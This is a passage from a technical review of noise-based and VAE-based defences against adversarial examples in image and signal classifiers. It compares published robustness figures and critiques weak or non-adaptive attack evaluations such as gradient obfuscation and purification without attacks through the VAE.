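| VIB, soft labels | 96.6% | 86.3% | 0.3% |
| Undefended design, PGD training | 97.9% | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| VIB without the Gaussian draw, soft labels, PGD training | 98.0% | 97.7% | 93.6% |

VIB is more robust than the undefended network under the one-step attack but much less robust under PGD, which agrees with what Korshunova and colleagues found at the same limit. Soft labels close most of the gap under PGD but do not make VIB more robust than the undefended network. Only adversarial training gives real protection at a limit of 0.3, and the best network no longer has VAE-style noise.

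The CIFAR-10 figures are less believable. At a perturbation limit of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the best network scored 75.8% under PGD, slightly above the highest AutoAttack result on RobustBench. The undefended network scored 46.4%, though a working attack should have reduced its accuracy to near zero. Qian and colleagues used standard attacks and don't describe an adaptive one.

*Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (Zhai and Zhang, 2021) suggests that the noise itself may be the problem. Its method also estimates mutual information with a second network, and it adds no noise to the features. "Adversarial" refers to the competition between this network and the encoder during training; the method does not train on adversarial examples. On MNIST, under FGSM with a limit of 0.1, it kept 72.1% accuracy, compared with 16.4% for VIB, 36.1% for dropout and 7.9% for an undefended network.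 On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.05, dropout did better than both bottleneck methods, with 46.5% accuracy compared with 41.8% for the new method and 38.7% for VIB.

Zhai and Zhang used two one-step gradient attacks and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. On MNIST, DeepFool needed changes about twice as large to fool the defended network as to fool the undefended one. They did not run PGD or an adaptive attack, so the comparison cannot show whether removing the noise made the network more robust or just changed its gradients.

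Bottlenecks can also save bandwidth in task-oriented communication, where a device such as a camera sends a server only the features the server needs for its task. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) compared a bottleneck near the end of the network with one near the input, which a small device can run more easily. With a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, FGSM reduced accuracy by 34 percentage points with the late bottleneck, 43 with the early one and 69 without a bottleneck. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy by only about 7 points with either bottleneck.

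Furutanpey and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks resist attacks that change a few pixels strongly better than attacks that change many pixels slightly. But their one-step attack did five times as much damage as a carefully optimised one, which is another sign of misleading gradients. The table also has an error somewhere, because it shows the undefended network losing 89 points from an accuracy of about 85%.

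All of those attacks came from a standard software library. Furutanpey and colleagues also tried an attack designed for VAEs, which alters an image to make the encoder represent it as a different one. This attack came closest to being adaptive. With "1" as the target on MNIST, an 18-layer network labelled 1,802 of the 10,000 digits as "1" with the bottleneck and 927 without it. The bottleneck made the target label more common in all three sizes of network they tested.

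### Work since 2025

Weak tests are still in use. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) proposes a new estimate of mutual information for the VIB loss and reports better robustness on MNIST than earlier versions. It used a single-step gradient attack with perturbation limits from 0.1 to 0.3, a type of test that the original VIB also passed.

Bottlenecks can also make a network less robust to corrupted training labels. When Huang, Sun and colleagues corrupted half of the CIFAR-10 training labels in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025), VIB fell to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while an ordinary network reached 79.4%.

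The idea has spread to other kinds of model. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to networks whose units communicate in brief pulses. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024) uses it to defend language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An attacker can rewrite an entire prompt, so robustness to small changes in pixels does not indicate how well such a defence works.

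The most credible recent figures come from information bottleneck distillation, which, unlike the variational information bottleneck, adds no noise to the features. A small network learns from a larger, adversarially trained teacher, and a penalty on the differences between their features replaces the KL term. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 51.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding a second teacher, trained only on unaltered images, raised these to 84.0% and 51.9%.

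AutoAttack tests a network without random draws much better than FGSM tests VIB, although AutoAttack is not adaptive. The result is respectable for a small network, but it is weak evidence for the bottleneck because the network also trains on adversarial examples, and Takahashi and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies adversarial training as the real source of robustness in this kind of distillation.

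## Training the feature noise to be large or well directed

In a VIB, the KL term pulls every spread towards 1 and every mean towards 0, so it limits how noisy the features can become. Several later classifiers keep the VAE's sampling layer but drop its standard normal prior. Some are trained to make the noise as large as the task allows, and others to point it in particular directions.

### Removing the limit on the spread

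In *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks* (2021), Yu, Yang and colleagues introduced SE-SNN. The network still computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each feature, but the prior is different. For a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu_0$ and spread $\sigma_0$, the KL divergence is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

A standard normal prior gives the usual VAE term. Yu and colleagues let $\sigma_0$ grow without limit, which expresses the belief that no feature is useful until training shows otherwise. The fraction then vanishes. The remaining $\ln \sigma_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is the same whatever the encoder does, so it has no effect on the gradients. Only $-\ln \sigma$ is left, and training minimises

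$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(y \mid z)\big] + \omega \max(0,\; b - \ln \sigma),$$

with the second term averaged over features and images. The constant $\omega$ sets its weight, and the margin $b$ is the point at which more noise stops earning a reward. For adversarial robustness, Yu and colleagues set $b$ to 16, which corresponds to a spread of about 8.9 million. In practice, then, only the classification loss holds the noise back.

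They describe the noise as a learned form of data augmentation, because the later layers see many noisy versions of each image's features and have to classify all of them correctly. This could make a network smoother, but the reward for noise doesn't depend on which features receive it. Doubling $\sigma$, the spread of a feature's noise, lowers $-\ln\sigma$ by 0.69 whether the feature is essential or useless.

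In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues used a version of the same reward to find units that they could delete from a network without losing accuracy. Training gave the least useful units a high spread and a negative mean. The next operation in the network replaces negative values with zero, so many of these units never passed anything on. This is useful for shrinking a network, but in a defence it would mean that much of the noise never reaches the output, as happens with collapsed latent variables in a VAE.

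Yu and colleagues tested adversarial robustness only on MNIST, using a network with the same layer sizes as the original VIB. They ran FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but not PGD, and averaged gradients over several draws. SE-SNN did better than VIB and several other noisy networks, and its lead under FGSM was greatest for large perturbations. At the largest perturbation limit, 0.5, accuracy well above 10% means that the attack failed, as it did against VIB, so SE-SNN's lead there is not evidence of robustness.

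MFDV-SNN (2022) rewards a large variance in every dimension of the noisy features during training (MFDV stands for "maximise feature distribution variance"). The paper reports that this simple change beat all previous noisy networks, with 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD and no adversarial training. That is higher than the roughly 75% that the best adversarially trained networks keep under AutoAttack.

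### Correlated noise and a bound on the damage

WCA-Net has a better theoretical basis. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, added the noise just before the final layer:

$$h(x) = W\big(f(x) + z\big) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

Here $f$ stands for all the earlier layers, $W$ contains one row of weights for each class, and $b$ is now a constant. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how large the noise is in each feature and how the noise in different features is correlated. $\Sigma$ is learned by reparameterisation, as in a VAE, but it is the same for every image.

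With two classes, the network needs only one score, and its sign gives the label. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct label when there is no noise. The noise adds $w^\top z$ to the score, where $w$ is the weight vector, and this has a spread of $s = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. A single draw therefore gives the wrong label with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$. If an attack can reduce the noiseless lead by at most $\Delta$, the error rate rises by at most

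$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-m}{s}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^\top \Sigma w}}.$$

The inequality holds because the slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. The resulting bound is a simplified version of the overlap bound, applied to the score instead of the features. If the attack can move the score by half a spread, the simplified bound is 0.199 and the overlap bound is 0.197. As the shift grows, the simplified bound becomes useless sooner than the overlap bound, because it passes 1 when $\Delta$ is about 2.5 spreads.

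The bound is a reason to make $w^\top \Sigma w$ large, and correlated noise does this more efficiently than independent noise. Suppose a score is the sum of two features, each with noise of variance 1. The variance of the score is 2 if the two noises are independent and 4 if they always rise and fall together. Independent noise can reach a variance of 4 only if the weights lie along a single feature, which restricts where the decision boundary can be.

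WCA-Net's training loss rewards a large $\ln(w_i^\top \Sigma w_i)$ for every class $i$. A network could increase this term just by enlarging its weights, so Eustratiadis and colleagues also penalised the size of the final layer's weights and of the covariance matrix.

They checked the bound on linear classifiers that separate zeros from ones in MNIST, where $\Delta$ is easy to calculate and PGD finds the best possible attack. The measured accuracy never fell below the bound's limit, and correlated noise gave more robust classifiers than independent noise. It is hard to find a useful limit on $\Delta$ for a deep network, so the bound guides training but does not certify robustness on CIFAR-10.

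### Two ways to raise the variance without becoming robust

If the mean grows in proportion to the spread, the variance rises but the noise obscures the feature no more than before. Suppose an SE-SNN feature has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.5, and both are multiplied by ten. The next layer can divide its weights by ten, which leaves the network's output unchanged on every draw, yet the spread reward improves by 2.3. An ordinary VAE would penalise this change heavily, because its KL term would rise from 1.04 to 82.4 nats. SE-SNN doesn't, because its infinite-variance prior removes the part of the KL term that keeps the means small.

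This trick does not work on WCA-Net, because dividing the weights by ten cancels the growth of the noise in $w^\top \Sigma w$. But its loss contains no term for $\Delta$. If the earlier layers make the noiseless features ten times larger and the noise stays the same, the lead and $\Delta$ both grow tenfold. The noise then has much less effect, but the alignment reward does not change.

The opposite failure occurs when the noise swamps the signal. The formula for two classes gives the following error rates for a single draw.

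| Case | Lead $m$ | Spread $s$ | Shift $\Delta$ | Error before attack | Error under attack | Bound on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 19.9 points |
| Everything ten times larger | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 19.9 points |
| Noise 100 times larger | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 0.2 points |
| Noise four times smaller | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 79.8 points |

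With 100 times the noise, an attack adds almost no errors because the classifier's predictions are already no better than chance. With a quarter of the noise, the bound is very weak, yet the classifier makes far fewer errors under attack than in any other row. The bound limits the gap between the error rates before and under attack, and a small gap is useful only if the error rate before the attack is also low.

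The formula also shows that once $\Delta$ exceeds $m$, when the attack can change the noiseless label, the prediction from each noise draw is wrong with probability above 50%. More noise lowers this probability towards 50% but never below it. The noise can therefore make a two-class network robust only by changing what the earlier layers learn during training.

WCA-Net adds noise just before a linear layer, so averaging the scores over very many draws gives the scores of the noiseless network. An attacker can therefore target the averaged prediction by switching off the noise and running PGD on the resulting deterministic network. SE-SNN instead applies a nonlinear function after the draw, so its noise can change the average scores.

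### The original results for WCA-Net

Eustratiadis and colleagues tested WCA-Net on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, averaging each gradient over 50 draws. They used control experiments to test several parts of the design separately.

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93.3% | 3.9% |
| Noise trained afterwards, other weights frozen | 93.1% | 41.6% |
| Independent noise | 93.1% | 55.9% |
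| Correlated noise (WCA-Net) | 93.2% | 71.4% |
| WCA-Net, average of 10 draws | 93.2% | 68.8% |
| WCA-Net with adversarial training | 88.1% | 70.4% |

At face value, correlated noise adds more than 15 points to independent noise, costs almost nothing on unaltered images and makes adversarial training unnecessary.

The network with frozen weights gives reason to doubt all of this. Without noise, it is a network trained in the ordinary way, so it should be about as fragile as the undefended one. The noise must also be small compared with the usual gap between the top two scores, since accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Adversarial examples for the noiseless network should therefore also fool the noisy one on most draws of the noise. The noisy network's accuracy of 41.6% under PGD suggests that the attack failed to find these examples, and the same failure could have inflated the figures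 for the other noisy networks.

In a further experiment with a limit of 8/255, PGD with 100 random restarts left 71.2% accuracy, but the black-box Square Attack left only 49.0%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is one sign of gradient obfuscation. Eustratiadis and colleagues concluded that WCA-Net did not show this sign, but they compared PGD with an attack that changes only a few pixels. Accuracy under PGD also fell strangely little as the allowed change grew, from 73.2% at 1/255 to 69.7% at 16/255.

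The Square Attack result also calls for some caution. Accuracy under that attack was already 51.7% at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and hardly fell as the limit grew. Some of the attack's successes may be chance errors that a retest on fresh draws of the noise would have removed.

### Smoothing the loss surface

A year later, largely the same team (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) showed in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* that PGD had been following misleading gradients. They plotted how the loss changes around an image and found that many defences make this loss surface bumpy. On a bumpy surface, the gradient at the attacker's current position is a poor guide to which direction will increase the loss over a larger distance.

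Suppose the loss along some direction is $u + 0.02\sin(100u)$. The loss rises overall, but the sine term makes its slope vary between $-1$ and 3, and the slope is negative at a third of positions. Expectation over transformation averages over the network's random draws at a single position, so it cannot correct a slope whose average over those draws has the wrong sign. Averaging the slope over 16 random nearby positions gives the right sign more than 99% of the time.

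The smoothing attack does this with images. At each step it makes $k$ copies of the current image, adds a little Gaussian noise $\eta_i$ to each, and computes the gradient for each copy under $n$ different draws of the network's own noise $\epsilon_j$:

$$\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(x + \eta_i, \epsilon_j, y).$$

The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step along the average. The main experiments used 16 copies and 16 draws, or 256 gradients per step. Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked four random defences, which they had retrained, and two non-random ones, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The random defences were SE-SNN, WCA-Net, PNI and Learn2Perturb. The last two learn how much noise to add at several layers. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

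| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA-Net | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries (no randomness) | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (no randomness) | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

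Even without smoothing, increasing the attack from ten to 100 steps brought SE-SNN's accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. The extra steps made little difference to WCA-Net, but smoothing lowered its accuracy by another 21 points. On CIFAR-100, with the same kind of network, smoothing lowered WCA-Net's accuracy from 39.0% to 10.8%.

A smoothed version of another gradient attack, which uses momentum and reduces the variation between successive gradients, lowered WCA-Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 34.8%, below the earlier 37.6%. All these attacks leave the noise on, so the network could be weaker still without it. WCA-Net may have some real robustness, since an undefended network's accuracy falls to about zero, but its robust accuracy is at most 34.8%, compared with the 44% that the early adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps under AutoAttack.

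The reason smoothing helps so much is less clear. With ten steps, WCA-Net's accuracy was 72.0% when the attack used neither technique, 58.4% when it averaged over 16 draws, 61.1% when it smoothed with 16 copies, and 53.3% when it did both. Eustratiadis and colleagues take this as evidence that the two techniques solve different problems, but the combination also used 16 times as many gradients as either technique alone. They tried up to 32 draws without smoothing, which was less effective than the combination, but not the 256 that would have matched its number of gradients. For the random defences, some of the gain may therefore come from a more accurate average. But smoothing also weakened the two defences without randomness, which have no noise to average out, so rough surfaces do seem to be part of the problem.

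### MFDV-SNN and the limits of a checklist

The smoothing experiments did not include MFDV-SNN, and nobody appears to have published a later test of it with a stronger attack. Its 79.6% has therefore not been refuted, but there are strong reasons to distrust it. MFDV-SNN rewards variance much as SE-SNN does, it uses no adversarial training, and the similar claim for WCA-Net did not hold up.

Its designers checked for gradient obfuscation using the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, name MFDV-SNN and WCA-Net among several defences checked this way. They argue that a defence can show none of the five signs and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

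Their counterexample is PNI, which had passed the checklist. They trained networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them at 4/255. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the versions with noise in the features were 55% to 56% accurate, compared with 50.9% for the same network without noise. When the attacker averaged over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy versions' accuracy fell to about 43%. The noise had made the network less robust, even though accuracy on unaltered images rose from 78% to 82%. The noise probably also weakened the attacks that generated the adversarial training images, so the network learned from easier examples.

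### Noise in the directions that attacks use

WCA-Net directs its noise along the classifier's weights, the direction that crosses the decision boundary most quickly. Work inspired by the brain suggests almost the opposite approach. Cortical neurons' responses to the same image vary between viewings, and some neuroscientists think this variation is greatest in directions that do not matter for the task. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) starts from this hypothesis.

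Noise serves a different purpose in each idea. In the bound for WCA-Net, the noise randomises the final decision, so it has to affect the score. Preble and colleagues use noise to train the later layers to ignore certain changes in the features, and noise that pushes images across the decision boundary would interfere with that training.

They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST and attacked its training images. For one layer, they calculated the covariance of the differences between the features of the attacked images and those of the originals. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the later layers on unaltered images. For comparison, they also tried the same noise without correlations between features ("independent, scaled") and independent noise with the same variance for every feature ("independent, equal").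 The total variance was the same in all three cases. With noise in the second layer and changes of up to 0.16, accuracy was as follows.

| Attack | Correlated noise | Independent, scaled | Independent, equal | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

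Since the total variance is equal, these differences come from the direction of the noise. A reward for variance alone, as in SE-SNN and MFDV-SNN, does not account for direction. But the advantage of correlated noise depends on the layer. With noise in the first layer and changes of up to 0.10, scaled independent noise gave 56% accuracy under the automatic version of PGD, compared with 49% for correlated noise.

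The noise doesn't have to come from the attack the network will face. A covariance derived from any one of the three gradient attacks worked about equally well against the others. Random Gaussian noise on the pixels also produced a useful covariance, which did slightly better under the largest attacks than one derived from an attack (33% compared with 25% at a limit of 0.18). So the useful structure may depend less on adversarial attacks than on how the early layers spread any fine disturbance across their features. Covariances from other changes, such as rotation or motion blur, gave little or no protection against attacks.

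Preble and colleagues do not report averaging gradients over random draws, so all the figures for noisy networks may be too high, and some kinds of noise may have disrupted the attacker's gradients more than others. However, the white-box attacks worked better than Square Attack, unlike in the tests of WCA-Net. The study also has no test with the noise switched off after training, which would show how much of the benefit remains in the weights.

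Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, so Preble and colleagues infer that they have not found its ideal shape. Standard adversarial training still did better, with 74% accuracy against PGD with a limit of 0.10, compared with 57% for the best noisy network. The researchers present their method as a proof of concept, not a competitive defence.

### Averaging features without learned noise

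If the benefit comes from averaging over slightly different features, a network may not need a sampling layer. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, leave a trained network unchanged. They shift the image by a few pixels, compute its features, shift the feature map back, and average over many such shifts. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 versions.

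"Stochastic resonance" is a term from signal processing for recovering a weak signal by adding small disturbances and averaging. Lao and colleagues use shifts as the disturbances, and they apply every shift in the range instead of choosing shifts at random, so the result is the same each time. No random choice is hidden from the attacker, so any protection must come from the averaging.

They argue that an adversarial change disturbs the features differently after each shift. If the disturbances are unrelated, averaging $N$ of them typically leaves a disturbance smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, or seven for 49 shifts. This holds if the attacker designed the change for the original network. An attacker who knows about the shifts can look for a change that disturbs the features in the same direction after every shift, and averaging would not shrink that disturbance.

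The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. Lao and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network that kept 46.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD. The defence raised this to 55.2%, and to 52.4% when the attacker computed gradients through every shifted copy. It needed no retraining, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 85%, so the six-point gain under the adaptive attack makes it more useful than most noise defences in this line of work.

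Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.8% with the defence and 44.1% without it. Lao and colleagues report no adaptive version of AutoAttack, although the standard version already left accuracy lower than their adaptive PGD did. They count it as a further advantage that an adaptive attack takes eight times as long, but a patient attacker could still run one. The real gain is probably smaller than the measured difference of about six points.

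## Using a VAE to clean the input or to do the classifying

VIB and its descendants keep a VAE's sampling step but discard its decoder. Two other kinds of defence keep the whole VAE. In purification, the VAE rebuilds the image to try to remove the adversarial change before an ordinary classifier labels it. In generative classification, the defender trains a model of what each class looks like and picks the class whose model best fits the image, without a separate classifier. Both kinds can draw $z$ at random, but they also use a decoder, so any protection could come from the noise or from the reconstruction.

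### Defense-VAE

Purification is based on the idea that natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial changes push an image out of that part. A VAE mostly produces images similar to its training images, so its reconstruction of an attacked horse image should keep the horse and remove the adversarial change. But ordinary VAE training rewards copying the input, so a good enough VAE may copy the adversarial change as well.

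Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, removed this reward. Their VAE receives an attacked image $x'$ and has to produce the clean image $x$:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x')}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x')\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

To label an image, the defence encodes it as 128 means and spreads, draws $z$, decodes $z$ into a new image and passes that image to the classifier. This takes about 9 seconds for 1,000 images. Defense-GAN, an earlier purifier, takes 442 seconds, because it searches for the best input to an image generator with 200 gradient steps from each of ten starting points.

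For each clean training image, Li and Ji made twelve attacked versions: four with FGSM, four with an FGSM variant that starts with a random step, and four with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The FGSM perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 0.4. In another version of the method, they fine-tuned the VAE and the classifier together. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three kinds of attack and several classifiers. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, which the classifiers sorted into men and women.

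| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Defense-VAE | Defense-VAE, fine-tuned | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 7.6% | 94.9% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0% | 10.3% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 82.6% |
| CelebA | 95.2% | 5.3% | 91.6% | 94.4% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 5.4% | 44.3% | 50.4% | 41.0% |

These attacks are white-box only in that the attacker knows the classifier. Li and Ji report no attack that computes gradients through the VAE, although nothing in a VAE prevents this. In the CIFAR-10 row, accuracy stayed near 50% even though FGSM could change each pixel value by 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks keep only about 75% accuracy at the usual limit, so a better attack almost certainly exists.

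The VAE also seems to have learned to undo particular attacks, which is a weakness because a real attacker could use one that wasn't in the training set. When Li and Ji left the Carlini-Wagner attack out of the training pairs, average accuracy under that attack on Fashion-MNIST fell from 84% to 38%, even with a classifier retrained on rebuilt images. Adding examples from DeepFool, which produces similar changes, raised it to 82%.

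On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-VAE also reversed the usual order of white-box and black-box FGSM attacks. Without a defence, accuracy was about 11% on examples computed on the classifier itself (white-box) and 27% on examples computed on a substitute network (black-box). With Defense-VAE, the figures were 82% and 77%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is a warning sign of gradient obfuscation, but here the cause is probably that the VAE had trained on examples computed on the classifier and had never seen any from the substitute.

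Li and Ji did not compare random draws of $z$ with its mean, so their results cannot show whether the draw helped. The defence's strong dependence on the attacks used in training suggests that most of the protection came from learned denoising. They also give no accuracy for unaltered images that pass through the VAE, which someone deploying the defence would need to know.

### Random reconstruction compared with JPEG

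Luo and Pfister (2018), in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, chose a VAE because of its randomness. They describe attack and defence as a zero-sum game. A player with a fixed strategy can be at a disadvantage in such games because the opponent can prepare the best reply to it. Choosing randomly prevents the opponent from doing this.

Luo and Pfister's experiments do not test that argument. The attacker knew the classifier but not that a VAE processed its input, so there was no attack adapted to the VAE for the randomness to disrupt. They also lowered the weight on the KL term to get sharper reconstructions, which made the VAE less random. They limited each random draw to between −5 and 5, but this had almost no effect because a standard normal draw falls outside that range less than once in a million times.

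Unlike Li and Ji, they trained the VAE only to copy clean images. They cut large photographs into patches of 16, 32 or 64 pixels a side and rebuilt each patch separately. They then averaged any overlaps and blurred the result slightly to hide the seams. The blur alone raised accuracy by roughly 10% on both clean and attacked images. The training patches came from the same 1,000 photographs used for testing, so the results may overstate the VAE's performance.

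The VAE clearly outperformed the baseline, JPEG compression, only on MNIST. JPEG discards fine detail in 8-by-8 blocks and involves no randomness. On CIFAR-10, with an FGSM change whose $L_2$ size was about 6% of the image's, accuracy was 12.4% with no defence, 48.3% with JPEG and 52.1% with the VAE. On the large photographs, the best JPEG setting reached 86.0% against the smallest changes and 54.8% against the largest, compared with 80.2% and 56.3% for the best single VAE.

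If an ordinary file format protects photographs about as well as a random VAE does, the protection comes from throwing away detail. The results with different patch sizes fit this explanation, because reconstructions that kept more detail did better against small changes and worse against large ones.

### VAEs that switch on and off between layers

A more ambitious use of randomness is to vary the defence itself. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, trained one VAE to rebuild the input and others to rebuild the features after each layer of a classifier. The network uses a random subset of these VAEs for each prediction. With one VAE for the input and one for each of seven layers, there are $2^8 = 256$ arrangements, and each extra VAE doubles the number. Adam and colleagues hoped that an attack designed for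 one arrangement would fail on most of the others.

The test used MNIST and a small network with room for three VAEs, which allowed eight arrangements. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.0% to 97.2%. The Carlini-Wagner attack had the following success rates.

| Attack computed on | VAEs in use | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | None | 99.0% |
| Undefended network | All three | 1.4% |
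| Undefended network | Random choice | 14.0% |
| Network with all three VAEs | All three | 97.7% |
| Network with random choice | Random choice | 98.4% |

The VAEs worked very well when the attacker ignored them but gave almost no protection when the attacker included them. Randomness made the defence slightly worse in both cases. If each VAE is on half the time, one prediction in eight uses no VAE, which alone would explain most of the 14.0%.

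Adam and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of arrangements, since an attack with many steps can encounter all eight. They expect that attacking a network of 25 or more layers would take too much computing. But their measurements suggest that the number of arrangements doesn't reliably indicate how hard the defence is to attack. An attack designed for all three VAEs also succeeded on 78% to 96% of predictions from arrangements that kept the input VAE on, but on at most 0.3% when it was off. The eight arrangements behaved more like two. The gradients were also split this way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.77 between arrangements that share the input VAE and about 0.19 to 0.25 otherwise.

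An attacker using expectation over transformation doesn't need to sample every arrangement either, only enough to average out the differences between their gradients. Adding layers makes the attack harder only if the new arrangements have different gradients. Adam and colleagues showed that training can produce such differences, though they did not build a defended network this way. About 17% of relevant attacks transferred between pairs of networks trained to have perpendicular gradients, compared with about 92% for pairs trained to have parallel ones.

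### Attacks that include the VAE

When a VAE is placed before a classifier, the two form one longer network, and reparameterisation lets an attacker who knows both compute gradients through all of it. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence wherever it is differentiable, specifically including preprocessing steps.

If part of a defence has no useful gradient, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence but replaces that part with a simpler function when computing the gradient. For a purifier, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged, which is nearly what the purifier does if it works well.

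*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this choice matters for a VAE. The network identified which of 40 people was speaking in a recording. The VAE rebuilt a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. It had been trained to remove ordinary noise and echoes, without any attacked recordings. It drew $z$ at random for each recording, with a learned spread that was the same for all recordings. The main attack was PGD without the random starting point, and its limits below are for sound waves scaled from −1 to 1.

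| Defence | Attacker's gradient | Unaltered recordings | PGD-type attack, 0.001 | PGD-type attack, 0.01 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact | 100% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| VAE | Approximate | 90.8% | 71.4% | 34.2% | 71.1% |
| VAE | Exact | 91.6% | 22.3% | 4.1% | 52.5% |
| Noise on the recording | Exact | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Noise on the recording, then VAE | Exact | 95.2% | 95.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |

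The same VAE keeps 71% accuracy when the attacker lacks its parameters, but only 22% when the attacker has them. Accuracies measured with attacks that approximate the gradient or ignore the VAE, including those for Defense-VAE, could easily be too high by a similar amount.

The last two rows compare the VAE with plain Gaussian noise added to the recording, using a classifier trained to tolerate such noise. The noise had a spread of 0.2, which is 200 times the smaller attack limit. With exact gradients, adding the VAE gave no significant improvement over the noise alone. The attacks were fairly short, so the figures for noise may also be too high, but the VAE's own random draw clearly did not provide comparable protection.

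### Radio beams

*Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a VAE purifier for mobile phone networks. A base station that uses very high frequencies has to aim a narrow beam at each phone. It measures signal strength on 13 wider beams, and a small neural network uses these readings to predict the best of 128 narrow beams, so the station doesn't have to try them all. An attacker who alters the 13 readings can make the station aim the wrong way.

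The VAE has eight latent variables and learns to turn both clean and attacked readings into clean ones. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned it together with the classifier, as was done with Defense-VAE. Without an attack or a defence, the classifier picked the best beam 90.3% of the time. The table gives its accuracy when the attacker knows the classifier but not the VAE. Attack size is the length of the attacker's change divided by the length of the readings.

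| Attack size | No defence | VAE | VAE, fine-tuned | Defensive distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.5% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| 32% | 45.5% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 4.7% | 72.4% | 85.4% | 45.3% |

The bottom row cannot measure true robustness. An attacker with that much freedom could replace the readings with genuine ones from a nearby spot where a different beam is best, and no purifier could detect the change. The attack failed because it took only a single gradient step, in a direction computed without the VAE. Khan and colleagues call this attacker "semi-white box" in their description but "white-box" in their results table, and they report no attack through the VAE. Their main competitor is defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had broken completely a decade earlier.

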